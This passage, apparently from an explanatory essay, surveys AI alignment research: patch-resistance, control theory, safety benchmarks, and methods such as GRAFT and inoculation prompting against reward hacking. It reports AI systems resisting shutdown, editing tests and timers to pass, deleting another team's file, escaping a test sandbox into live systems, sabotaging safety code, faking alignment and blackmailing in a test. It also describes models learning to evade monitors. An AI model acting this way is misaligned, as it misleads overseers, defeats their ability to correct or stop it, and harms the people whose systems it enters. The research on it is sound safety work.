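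Another of the team's cases shows that a fix for one model may not work on others. While working through mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this instruction. The team had explained Gemini's behaviour well enough to change it, but could not tell which other models the explanation applied to.

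Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 experiments with human comparisons, defends practical fixes on different grounds. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argues that researchers can hardly study the harder failures until someone has built the basic solution, because before then they can only guess which failures will survive it, and mundane ones get in the way. He answers the objection that RLHF hides problems by saying that developers can still train models without it and would have patched the superficial failures some other way.

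Events have partly supported him. The overoptimisation laws of 2022 came from researchers who had RLHF to work with and could push it until it failed. The drawback was that RLHF also made models more attractive to customers. One critic guessed, on little evidence, that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with most of its success. Christiano answered that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well, and guessed, also on little evidence, that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

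Christiano doesn't think every improvement to RLHF is progress on alignment, and in 2021 he left OpenAI to return to theory. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* criticises his later work, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that alignment is likely to progress the same way. That inference is shaky because a test score generally reveals when a hack fails to make a model more capable, but a hack that teaches a model to recognise tests can look like a success.

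### Searching where the light is

LeCun compared theorists who stick to methods they can analyse to a person who looks for lost keys under a street light, knowing he lost them elsewhere. Seven years later John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), used the same joke to criticise researchers whose work is mostly empirical. He believes most people in the field choose problems because they are easy, and that this is why the field has not developed the theory he had hoped for.

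Wentworth attributes this to a selection effect. Suppose two new researchers each get a short grant. Alice takes a central problem, discovers after some months that she has no idea how to solve it, and moves to another field. Bob takes an easier problem, produces some small results and gets another grant. Funders can see Bob's results but can't measure whether they matter, so over time the field fills with researchers like Bob. Wentworth adds that people also turn away from hard problems by reflex. A researcher may notice that a system that tampers with its own sensors makes its failures undetectable, so trial and error won't work. She sees no way to begin and goes back to something easier.

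The selection effect is plausible, but Wentworth assumes that the easy problems are the wrong ones, while admitting that under his model they could be the right ones. One later reviewer replied that much of what he attacks is a sensible focus on problems that can be solved, and accused him of getting checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people in one training programme. Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, which assumes that they would choose better problems.

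The effect also applies to theorists. A theorem about a simplified system is a visible result too, as were the stability proofs for adaptive controllers that came before Rohrs's counterexamples. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* fairly defends both camps by arguing that someone who wants to understand the terrain, and not just recover the keys, can reasonably start where it is lit and work outwards. This approach works if the unlit terrain is similar.

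### Patches and the nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, has a more specific reason to expect that repairs won't accumulate. In an example from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, programmers build a system to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and it plans to use cocaine. They penalise every listed drug, and it looks for a new one. They forbid it to administer drugs by force, and it plans an advertising campaign for heroin.

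Let Uᵢ be the system's objective after i repairs and Pᵢ the next penalty, so that

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ.

The penalty removes the plan that the programmers saw, but it doesn't change whatever made that plan score well. The highest-scoring plan that remains is therefore often a similar one that the penalty doesn't quite cover. This may go unnoticed for some time, because the similar plan may become available only when the system grows more capable.

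The argument holds only if the system searches for whatever scores well, there are too many possible plans for people to check, and people cannot state exactly what they value. The second condition fails in noughts and crosses, since anyone can list all nine squares and confirm that no other square is a disguised version of the centre.

Richness matters because it multiplies the number of patches needed. As a rough calculation, suppose bad plans can differ in several independent respects, and each patch covers a tenth of the range in each respect. Programmers would need 10 patches to cover every bad plan if there were one such respect, and a million if there were six. They would do much better with a theory that identified the feature the bad plans share. Yudkowsky suggests permitting only plans of approved kinds instead of forbidding bad ones, although somebody then has to define the approved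 kinds.

People who accept the argument call a problem *patch-resistant* when simple fixes tend to move the difficulty elsewhere, though the problem may still be solvable. After their designer changed the score for jumping, the simulated creatures tipped over, as the argument predicts. The potential-based bonus is a counterexample, because it closed off every profitable loop at once. It succeeded because Ng and colleagues had worked out what all the loops had in common.

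A commenter on the Arbital page, apparently Christiano, accepts the reasoning but doubts that it applies to anything sensible people will build. He thinks a system that maximises a handwritten goal minus a list of exceptions is obviously hopeless, so people will build something else. RLHF is partly such an alternative, because a person's judgement of one clip changes the predicted reward of many similar clips, so each correction reaches further than a single prohibition. But the reward model still has errors and training still searches for high scores, so the first two conditions remain. Yudkowsky's argument loosely passes the prediction test, because it implies that a developer should look for the next failure near the last one, but it gives no way to calculate how many patches will be enough.

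### Failures that engineers can survive

Both sides can cite the Wright brothers. They had no adequate theory of flight, discarded the published tables of air pressure as unreliable, and learned by experiment. But they learned mostly without risking a powered airplane. They studied birds, flew gliders from the ground like kites, and measured small wings in a wind tunnel they had built. Otto Lilienthal, whose death had prompted them to take up the problem, had lost control of a glider and broken his neck. When the brothers rode their gliders, they stayed low, over soft sand.

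Engineers can learn from a failure only if they survive it, notice it and get to try again. The risk also grows with the number of failures they need to learn from. If a field needs 100 failures to understand its machines, and each has an independent 1% chance of being beyond repair, the chance of at least one irreparable failure is 63%. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, the overall chance is about 1%. A steam engine that failed could kill the people near it, but other engineers could still learn from the accident and try again. People who fear that a very capable AI system could escape human control think nobody would get to try again after such a failure, so they don't accept the history of steam as a guide.

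An AI developer who wanted to copy the Wrights would need an equivalent of their wind tunnel, a cheap system whose failures match those of the expensive one. Pan and colleagues found abrupt changes in larger agents, which is a reason to doubt that the failures would match. An AI model may also behave better because it is being tested, a problem the Wrights didn't have with wings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% was a failure that anyone who trusted the test would have missed.

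Apollo Research, which tests AI models for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals their developers didn't intend, has changed its priorities for this reason. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* ranks tests of current models below research on how scheming might arise in later ones, because such tests "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Its *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) argues that if training accidentally rewards scheming, developers might not be able to detect it afterwards, because the model would be evading their tests. They would have to predict the problem before the training run. It also argues that even if a technique removed all misalignment from today's models, developers wouldn't know whether it would work on more capable ones.

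Apollo therefore wants scaling laws for scheming, like those that relate a model's abilities to its size. In one of its illustrations, larger models understand their graders better, so gaming the grader earns reward in more training environments. Success in one environment makes a model more likely to try gaming in others, so gaming becomes more common as models grow. Apollo presents this as a toy model, not a prediction. The programme depends on the assumption that the pressure towards scheming comes from long training with rewards, not from design details that will soon change.

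Apollo shares the theory side's aims but not its methods, because it needs misbehaving models to study. It says it now has natural examples. Christiano likewise expects most useful safety work to come from people working with nearly dangerous systems. They disagree less about whether to learn from failures than about whether the lessons will arrive in time.

### Borrowing a theory from control engineers

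If reinforcement learning won't produce its own theory soon, researchers could adapt an existing one. Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that much alignment research consists of observations about particular models, and that nobody can rigorously compare or generalise these observations. He proposes dividing an AI system into ten layers, from the physical hardware to society, and stating for each layer what engineers can measure, what they can change and how it affects adjacent layers. He would then apply control theory within and between layers.

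In his example, w is the list of a model's internal weights, u is the change made at each training step, and y is a measure of behaviour such as a toxicity score. With random noise ξ and v, the two layers obey

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − uₜ + ξₜ and yₜ = cᵀwₜ + vₜ.

The second equation means that y is a fixed weighted sum of the weights. A standard controller can then keep the weights near a target, w\*, at the lowest quadratic cost.

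Perrier calls this a toy model, and two of its simplifications remove most of the difficulty. First, c is known, so it is easy to find weights that produce the wanted score. In a real language model, nobody understands how the weights relate to behaviour. Second, y responds to only one combination of the weights, so everything else about the model can change while y stays on target, including things that may matter to users. Perrier also suggests linking the two layers with LQG control, but Doyle proved that this method has no guaranteed safety margin. His suggestion of robust control is probably sounder, because it requires engineers to state how wrong their model might be.

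A looser version of the proposal uses the idea of feedback without the equations. Engineers sending a spacecraft to Mars measure its course and correct it on the way, because small errors at launch would otherwise grow to millions of kilometres. Developers of a system that keeps learning, or that helps to build its successor, might likewise keep correcting it instead of trying to instil perfect values at the start.

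Control theory limits how long developers can take to correct a model. Suppose the model's departure from its intended behaviour doubles every week if left alone, and developers correct it in proportion to the latest measurement. This can keep the model stable only if the delay between a departure and its correction is less than 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, doubling times, which here is about ten days. If the doubling time falls to a day, the limit falls to about a day and a half. Pausing the system during testing would help, provided it stays paused.

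The plan also needs a sensor that measures the right thing. A spacecraft's position doesn't depend on whether anyone is tracking it, but a model that recognises a test can give a good reading and behave differently afterwards. Feedback would then keep the reading on target even when the behaviour was not, as with the factory employee who held his thermometer under the tap. Control engineers had no general theory of what a system should aim for, so AI researchers can't borrow one from them.

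### Who pays, and what gets measured

Incentives can explain why people work on patches or theories, but not which approach is right. A company whose model embarrasses it in front of customers has an obvious reason to pay for a repair. It has much less reason to pay for a theory that also covers its competitors' models unless, like AT&T, it expects to gain from the theory itself. Apollo chose to focus on models that behave well in training to protect a hidden goal, partly because it thinks companies are unlikely to tackle this problem without scientific evidence.

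Money may also influence beliefs. Wentworth imagines the head of an AI company who needs a safety strategy and consults two thinkers. One considers the race to build powerful AI incompatible with safety, and the company adopts the other's view. Google DeepMind's team asks whether it favours practical work because it has to look useful to Google, and answers that it has a lot of autonomy. People outside the AI companies have also argued for practical work, which is better evidence against this explanation than the team's own answer.

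Apollo Research has commercial interests of its own. It sells Watcher, a product that blocks unwanted actions by coding agents, and in January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose. Like AT&T, it has both a product and a research group. It hopes that failures in customers' systems will improve its research on monitoring, but it does not describe a similar benefit to its theory of scheming.

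Publication adds another incentive, because a higher score on a safety benchmark is easy to report. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether such scores measure anything apart from general ability. They combined 26 chat models' results on twelve ordinary capability tests into one score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71%. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on various safety benchmarks, where higher always meant safer. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are the same, and −100% means that one reverses the other.

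| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
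| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of two American college-entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, correlate at about 82%. A developer who trains a larger model will therefore usually see its ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores rise, and can announce progress on safety without doing any safety research, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. The formula used to calculate a score can affect the correlation as much as the topic being tested. Two measures of how well language models judge their own uncertainty correlated with accuracy at 96% and 20%, because the first also gives credit for accuracy.

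A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since more capable models may really hold fewer misconceptions. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier. But the results help show which problems ordinary product work can be expected to fix. Where safety rises with capability, companies will improve it by building more capable models, whether or not they learn why it improves. Sycophancy got worse as the models became more capable, so a company that only increased capability would have had more sycophancy to fix.

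## Language models that cheat their graders, and the fixes developers applied

Early RLHF relied on people's opinions of an answer. For code and mathematics, developers increasingly use a program to check whether an answer is right. Some models learned to pass the check without doing the work, and by 2026 this had become a problem for companies that sell AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves.

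### Why automatic grading created a commercial problem

A program can grade an answer in seconds by comparing a number with the known solution or by running software tests. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) points out that training with such grades usually rewards only the final outcome and doesn't constrain the reasoning before it. Suppose a customer wants a function that sorts lists, and three tests check it. A model can earn full marks by writing the function, by storing the three expected answers, or by editing the tests so that they always pass.

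A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose that, of eight attempts at a hard problem, one solves it honestly, one passes by editing the tests, and six fail. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and both passes are 0.75 above it, so training reinforces editing the tests as strongly as solving the problem. If the model cannot yet solve the problem honestly, training reinforces only the attempt that edits the tests.

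When an AI agent cheats on its tests, the customer gets software that passes them but doesn't work. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model sorted them into overlapping categories, the largest of which is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports. Reward hacking accounts for 217 and tampering with tests for 45, and 121 reports describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and without a count of all the tasks agents performed, they can't show how common the problem is. But they show that customers notice it, which gives companies a reason to pay for fixes.

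### From flattery to a break-in

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Three days later the company began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

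In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of software tasks and 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. METR thought the gap might exist because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the research tasks. In one case, o3 had to make a program faster and instead tampered with the timer. METR then asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. A misunderstanding of the task is therefore unlikely to explain the cheating.

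The most serious case came a year later. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic's AI agents cheat far less than competitors"). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in, interpreted the agents' behaviour as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) try to measure a similar tendency, reward-seeking, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking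 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

Anthropic then searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the systems tested were not quite the same as those available to customers.

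Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security and two faults in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Mythos 5, for example, kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that they were real. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. According to Nolan, both companies identified their RL environments (the sets of tasks and graders used in training) as a source of the problem.

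In September Anthropic said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a security exercise that has no legitimate solution because it is misconfigured. It also said reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### Changing the task, the grader or the penalty

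Developers can reword or replace the task, improve the grader, penalise the cheating they detect, control what training changes in the model after each attempt, or alter the model's internal activity while it learns.

The easiest fix is to reword the task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program, in a test described as one of "your ability". Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. He added a file that defined "your own ability" as what one can work out by reasoning alone, and Astra then played five games without the engine and lost. The change is large, but five games are too few to rule out a remaining cheating rate as high as 45%.

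Clearer wording helps less when the model has already received a plain prohibition. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure.

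A faulty grader is clearest in Countdown-Code, a training environment based on a number game. The model has to reach a target with each given number used once, so it can make 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. It returns its answer as a short program, along with a copy of the test that checks it. The environment then runs the test that the model returned, which leaves three ways to cheat:

- The model can return a test that always passes.
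- It can delete the check that each number appears once, and then answer 5 + 5 + 5 + 7.
- It can swap the problem for an easier one and solve that.

The obvious fix is for the environment to keep its own copy of the test. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used such a hidden test to measure cheating but left it out of training, to imitate the many real tasks for which nobody can write a perfect grader. When checking the outcome is not enough, a developer can also examine how the model reached it. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* looks for signs of cheating in the model's gradients, the changes to its weights that training would make in response to an answer.

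When developers can't fix the grader, they often add a monitor, such as a keyword detector or another language model, and subtract points from any attempt it flags. The model may still cheat in ways the monitor misses.

### Changing the model's internal activity

*Preventative steering* modifies the model instead of the score. Researchers record the model's internal activity during attempts where it cheats and attempts where it doesn't. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with cheating. They add this direction to the model's activity throughout training and remove it afterwards.

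If the added direction already makes cheating likely, training has to change the weights less, so less of the tendency to cheat remains once the direction is removed. Inoculation prompting applies the same idea through an instruction in the training prompt. In Countdown-Code, both methods reduced the cheating that the model learned, but neither eliminated it.

### GRAFT

Ward and colleagues proposed a method called GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), which controls where in the model training stores what it learns. It needs a monitor, but the monitor can miss whole categories of cheating. The method has five steps:

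1. Freeze the original model and add two equal sets of new neurons to every layer, the *retain adapter* and the *forget adapter*.
2. Let the model attempt the training tasks with both adapters switched on, and grade the attempts as usual. The monitor doesn't affect the score.
3. If the monitor does not flag an attempt, update both adapters. If it does, update only the forget adapter, with twice the usual strength.
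4. Alongside this, train the model with only the retain adapter switched on, in a separate *anchor* environment that offers no way to cheat.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The fourth step trains the model without the forget adapter, because customers will use it in that form and no other step trains it that way.

In the example of eight attempts, suppose the monitor flags the one that edited the tests. GRAFT leaves it out of the average, which is then 1/7, or about 0.14. The honest solution is 0.86 above this average and each of the six failures is 0.14 below it, so the differences used to update the retain adapter add up to zero. With the average of all eight attempts, 0.25, they would have added up to −0.75, and training would on the whole have discouraged whatever the model did honestly. The flagged attempt is also 0.86 above GRAFT's average, but it updates only the forget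 adapter.

Ward and colleagues tried this on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code. After initial training on examples, the model cheated 4.7% of the time. Their monitor caught every test that always passes and nothing else.

| Method | What it changes | Cheating after training |
|---|---|---|
| No fix | Nothing | Most attempts, nearly all by a test that always passes |
| Reward penalty | The score of flagged attempts | About 26%, by deleting the check on the numbers |
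| Two adapters, monitor ignored | Deletes one adapter after training | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Which adapter learns from flagged attempts | Almost none |

A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought the model with the reward penalty was entirely honest. Before the deletion, the GRAFT model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of its attempts. After it, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the original model in a version of the game that allowed no cheating. The third row shows that deleting an adapter is not enough by itself.

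A smaller experiment shows how a penalty for detected cheating can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The model answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and earned 1 point for the right answer. On questions about colour, a faulty grader added 0.1 for the words "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed", and a monitor caught all of these except "indeed". With the penalty, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. This was one of six small environments, and GRAFT avoided the shift towards undetected cheating in all of them. However, these six runs also used the penalty to some extent. When Ward and colleagues left out the anchor training, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two environments.

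Ward and colleagues also tested a version of GRAFT on a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from recorded coding sessions instead of by trial and error. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and the researchers labelled only a fifth of those. They then gave the trained model 99 new tasks and told it to cheat. The GRAFT model cheated on none, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods, including GRAFT, cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so those results barely distinguish the methods. Each method had only one training run. The researchers also acknowledge that a customer might object to a model that ignores an instruction.

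GRAFT loses some of what the model learns about the intended task, because that learning ends up in the forget adapter and is removed with it. A plain penalty often gave better performance on that task. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, there are no honest solutions left to reinforce. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that they used small models and simple monitors. They also chose environments where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice.

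### How often models cheat now

The best independent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The table gives eight results from Gray Swan and InternetUA.

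| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some developers, but not all, have clearly reduced cheating on ordinary tasks to a low level. The size of the drop is less certain. METR's figures for o3 came from different tasks, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Google DeepMind's newer models cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they may differ from it in size and purpose as well as age. The table also doesn't show which fixes the leading companies used.

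If an agent has a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task and the tasks are independent, it has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks.

The measured rate of cheating also depends heavily on the kind of task and on how closely someone checks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Kouremetis notes that one earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found cheating in only 0.3% of records. When he checked 1,518 records individually, 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

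Agents that work in teams can cheat much more often than the same agents alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. When the agents read that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejections by an AI reviewer helped only partly, since 34% of agents that saw one still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. A developer who tests one agent at a time would miss most of this cheating.

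An average rate also counts a deleted file the same as a break-in. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about four months after the Hugging Face incident, so its low score doesn't contradict what happened in July. But the incident happened during a hard security test, with models that could find an unknown flaw, and 25 ordinary tasks may give little information about what a model will do in such a test.

### Did any of the explanations predict anything?

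OpenAI did not need to know why the GPT-4o update had failed in order to withdraw it, because it could go back to the previous version. Its later account implies that giving users' ratings more weight tends to make a model more flattering. Other developers can check this, but OpenAI worked it out only after the update had failed. METR's suggestion about visible scoring programs similarly gives developers a sensible rule, to hide the grader where they can, but METR had not tested the effect of visibility while holding everything else constant.

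Hoang's explanation worked better on a small scale. If Astra used the engine because the task was vague, a definition should have stopped it, and it did. But the explanation doesn't generalize far, because Kouremetis's models kept cheating after he listed what they must not do. The shift from web searches to probing the infrastructure fits Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy.

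Anthropic's repairs to its environments look like local fixes. Each removes a known source of bad rewards, and the new tests target behaviours that have already caused problems. The company hasn't offered a rule for finding faulty environments before models exploit them, and it describes the subject as "unsettled science".

GRAFT comes closest to having a theory among these fixes. Ward and colleagues stated the conditions it is meant for, including a monitor whose blind spots a model can learn. They expected it to work because the monitor never changes the score. A model therefore earns nothing extra by evading the monitor, so training shouldn't favour undetected cheating over detected cheating. This prediction held in Countdown-Code and, with the small added penalty, in the six smaller environments.

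It is less clear why cheating that the monitor missed also disappears, because those attempts earn full reward and update both adapters. Ward and colleagues offer three possible mechanisms. The first is that a model that already cheats in a detectable way gains little from trying another way. This fits Countdown-Code but can't explain the result with recorded sessions, where the examples were fixed. The second is that the forget adapter may already make undetected cheating likely, which would leave the retain adapter less to learn. The third is that the forget adapter may absorb most of each update because it already contains features related to cheating. They describe their evidence for the last two as limited. Until researchers know why undetected cheating disappears, a developer can't tell in advance whether an unfamiliar kind of cheating will disappear with the forget adapter or remain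 in the model that customers use.

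## Whether a training fix carries over to new situations

A fix based on a correct explanation should also work in situations where nobody applied it. Since late 2025, researchers have tested this by training language models in one setting and measuring their behaviour in others. They found that both fixes and faults can carry over.

### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat at programming tasks. They then trained it with RL on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, choosing tasks it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. In settings unrelated to the training, it faked agreement with its developers' aims, cooperated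 with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research (also described by Khalifa, Khan and colleagues in *Countdown-Code*, 2026). When the researchers asked for help with a tool for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to weaken the tool about 12% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF used chat-like examples and made the model behave well in chats, but the misconduct continued when the model worked as an agent. Three other measures helped: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and using a method called inoculation prompting.

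Whether learning to cheat leads to other misconduct seems to depend on the model. In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models of several sizes. The models reliably learned to cheat, but other misconduct followed only some of the time.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* changes how a model interprets cheating without trying to stop it. During training, developers add an instruction that presents the cheating as acceptable, and they remove it before anyone uses the model. In Anthropic's experiment, adding one line reduced other misconduct by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated on more than 99% of the training tasks.

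This trick is useful, and its success is also evidence for one explanation of why cheating does wider damage to a model. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspected that a model associates cheating with bad character because people who knowingly break rules tend to do other harm too in the human writing it learned from. If so, cheating should do less damage when an instruction permits it, much as bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar. If repetition alone causes the damage, permission should make no difference, because the model performs the same acts for the same rewards. Penalizing cheating can't distinguish between these explanations, because it removes the cheating itself.

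A simpler explanation, the one behind preventative steering, also fits: training has less to change when cheating is already likely. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time, the instruction raises this to 90%, and training raises it further to 99%. Measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), training has to add 2.4 with the instruction and 7.5 without it. If the two effects add up, removing the instruction leaves a model that cheats 37% of the time instead of 99%. This explanation doesn't involve the model's character. Testing an instruction that made cheating equally likely but described it as wrong would help to separate the two explanations. Only the explanation based on meaning implies that this instruction would protect the model less than the original one.

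### A penalty that reached other tasks

Khalifa and colleagues compared inoculation prompting with simpler fixes in the number game that Ward and colleagues also used for GRAFT. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 example solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the game's test, about 1.2% of which had passed by cheating. Without the examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat during RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not, but when it was trained on the examples before RL, it cheated on 96% of puzzles. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all after the same training.

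The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where the models could see up to three of the tests for each problem. Of the Qwen model's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. This model had cheated in the number game by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval it usually cheated by storing the answers to the visible tests, so it had learned something broader than one trick. A language model judged the solutions, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial.

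Khalifa and colleagues then tried several fixes on the Qwen model. All of them brought cheating in the game below 20%, but they had very different effects on how many puzzles the model solved honestly.

| Fix | Honest solutions during RL |
|---|---|
| Strict instruction not to touch the test | Fell to zero |
| Milder instruction not to touch the test | Settled near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Fell early, then partly recovered |
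| Penalty for detected cheating | Recovered and kept rising |
| Removing the cheating examples before training | Reached about 78%, the highest |

The penalty subtracted p (0.25, 0.5 or 0.75) from the 1 point that a successful cheat would otherwise earn. A model that can always cheat successfully earns 1 − p per puzzle by cheating, so it scores higher by working honestly only if it can solve more than that share of the puzzles. That threshold is 75% when p = 0.25 and 25% when p = 0.75, which may be why larger penalties worked better.

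The penalties also reduced cheating outside the game, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode practice problems. The developers had penalised only edited files, not stored answers, so a fix for one kind of cheating reduced another. We would expect the opposite from Yudkowsky's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy. But 15% is still five times the model's original rate on HumanEval. The penalties prevented much of the harm that RL would have done, but they did not make the model more honest than it was originally.

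In the same game, Ward and colleagues' penalty had led to cheating that their partial monitor missed. Khalifa and colleagues could detect every cheat by checking whether the model had altered a file, but few real tasks allow such complete detection.

Inoculation prompting was the weaker fix in this comparison. But Khalifa and colleagues measured cheating and puzzle-solving, not sabotage or deceit, so their result isn't evidence against the explanation that inoculation prompting is used to test.

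Filtering the examples did best, but *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports that removing bad examples from training data often works surprisingly poorly. Engels and Nanda studied versions of Google's Gemini that had learned only from example answers and had odd traits, such as confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail in a contrived test. These traits came largely from the teacher model that had written the examples. For some small sets of questions, having a different teacher answer them removed the trait, while dropping the questions did not. A program can detect cheating in the number game, but a trait such as a willingness to blackmail may leave faint traces across thousands of harmless answers that no filter would flag.

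### Training on reasons

In the blackmail test, an AI model that handles a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude 4 models threatened to expose him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for a fix that would also work in other situations.

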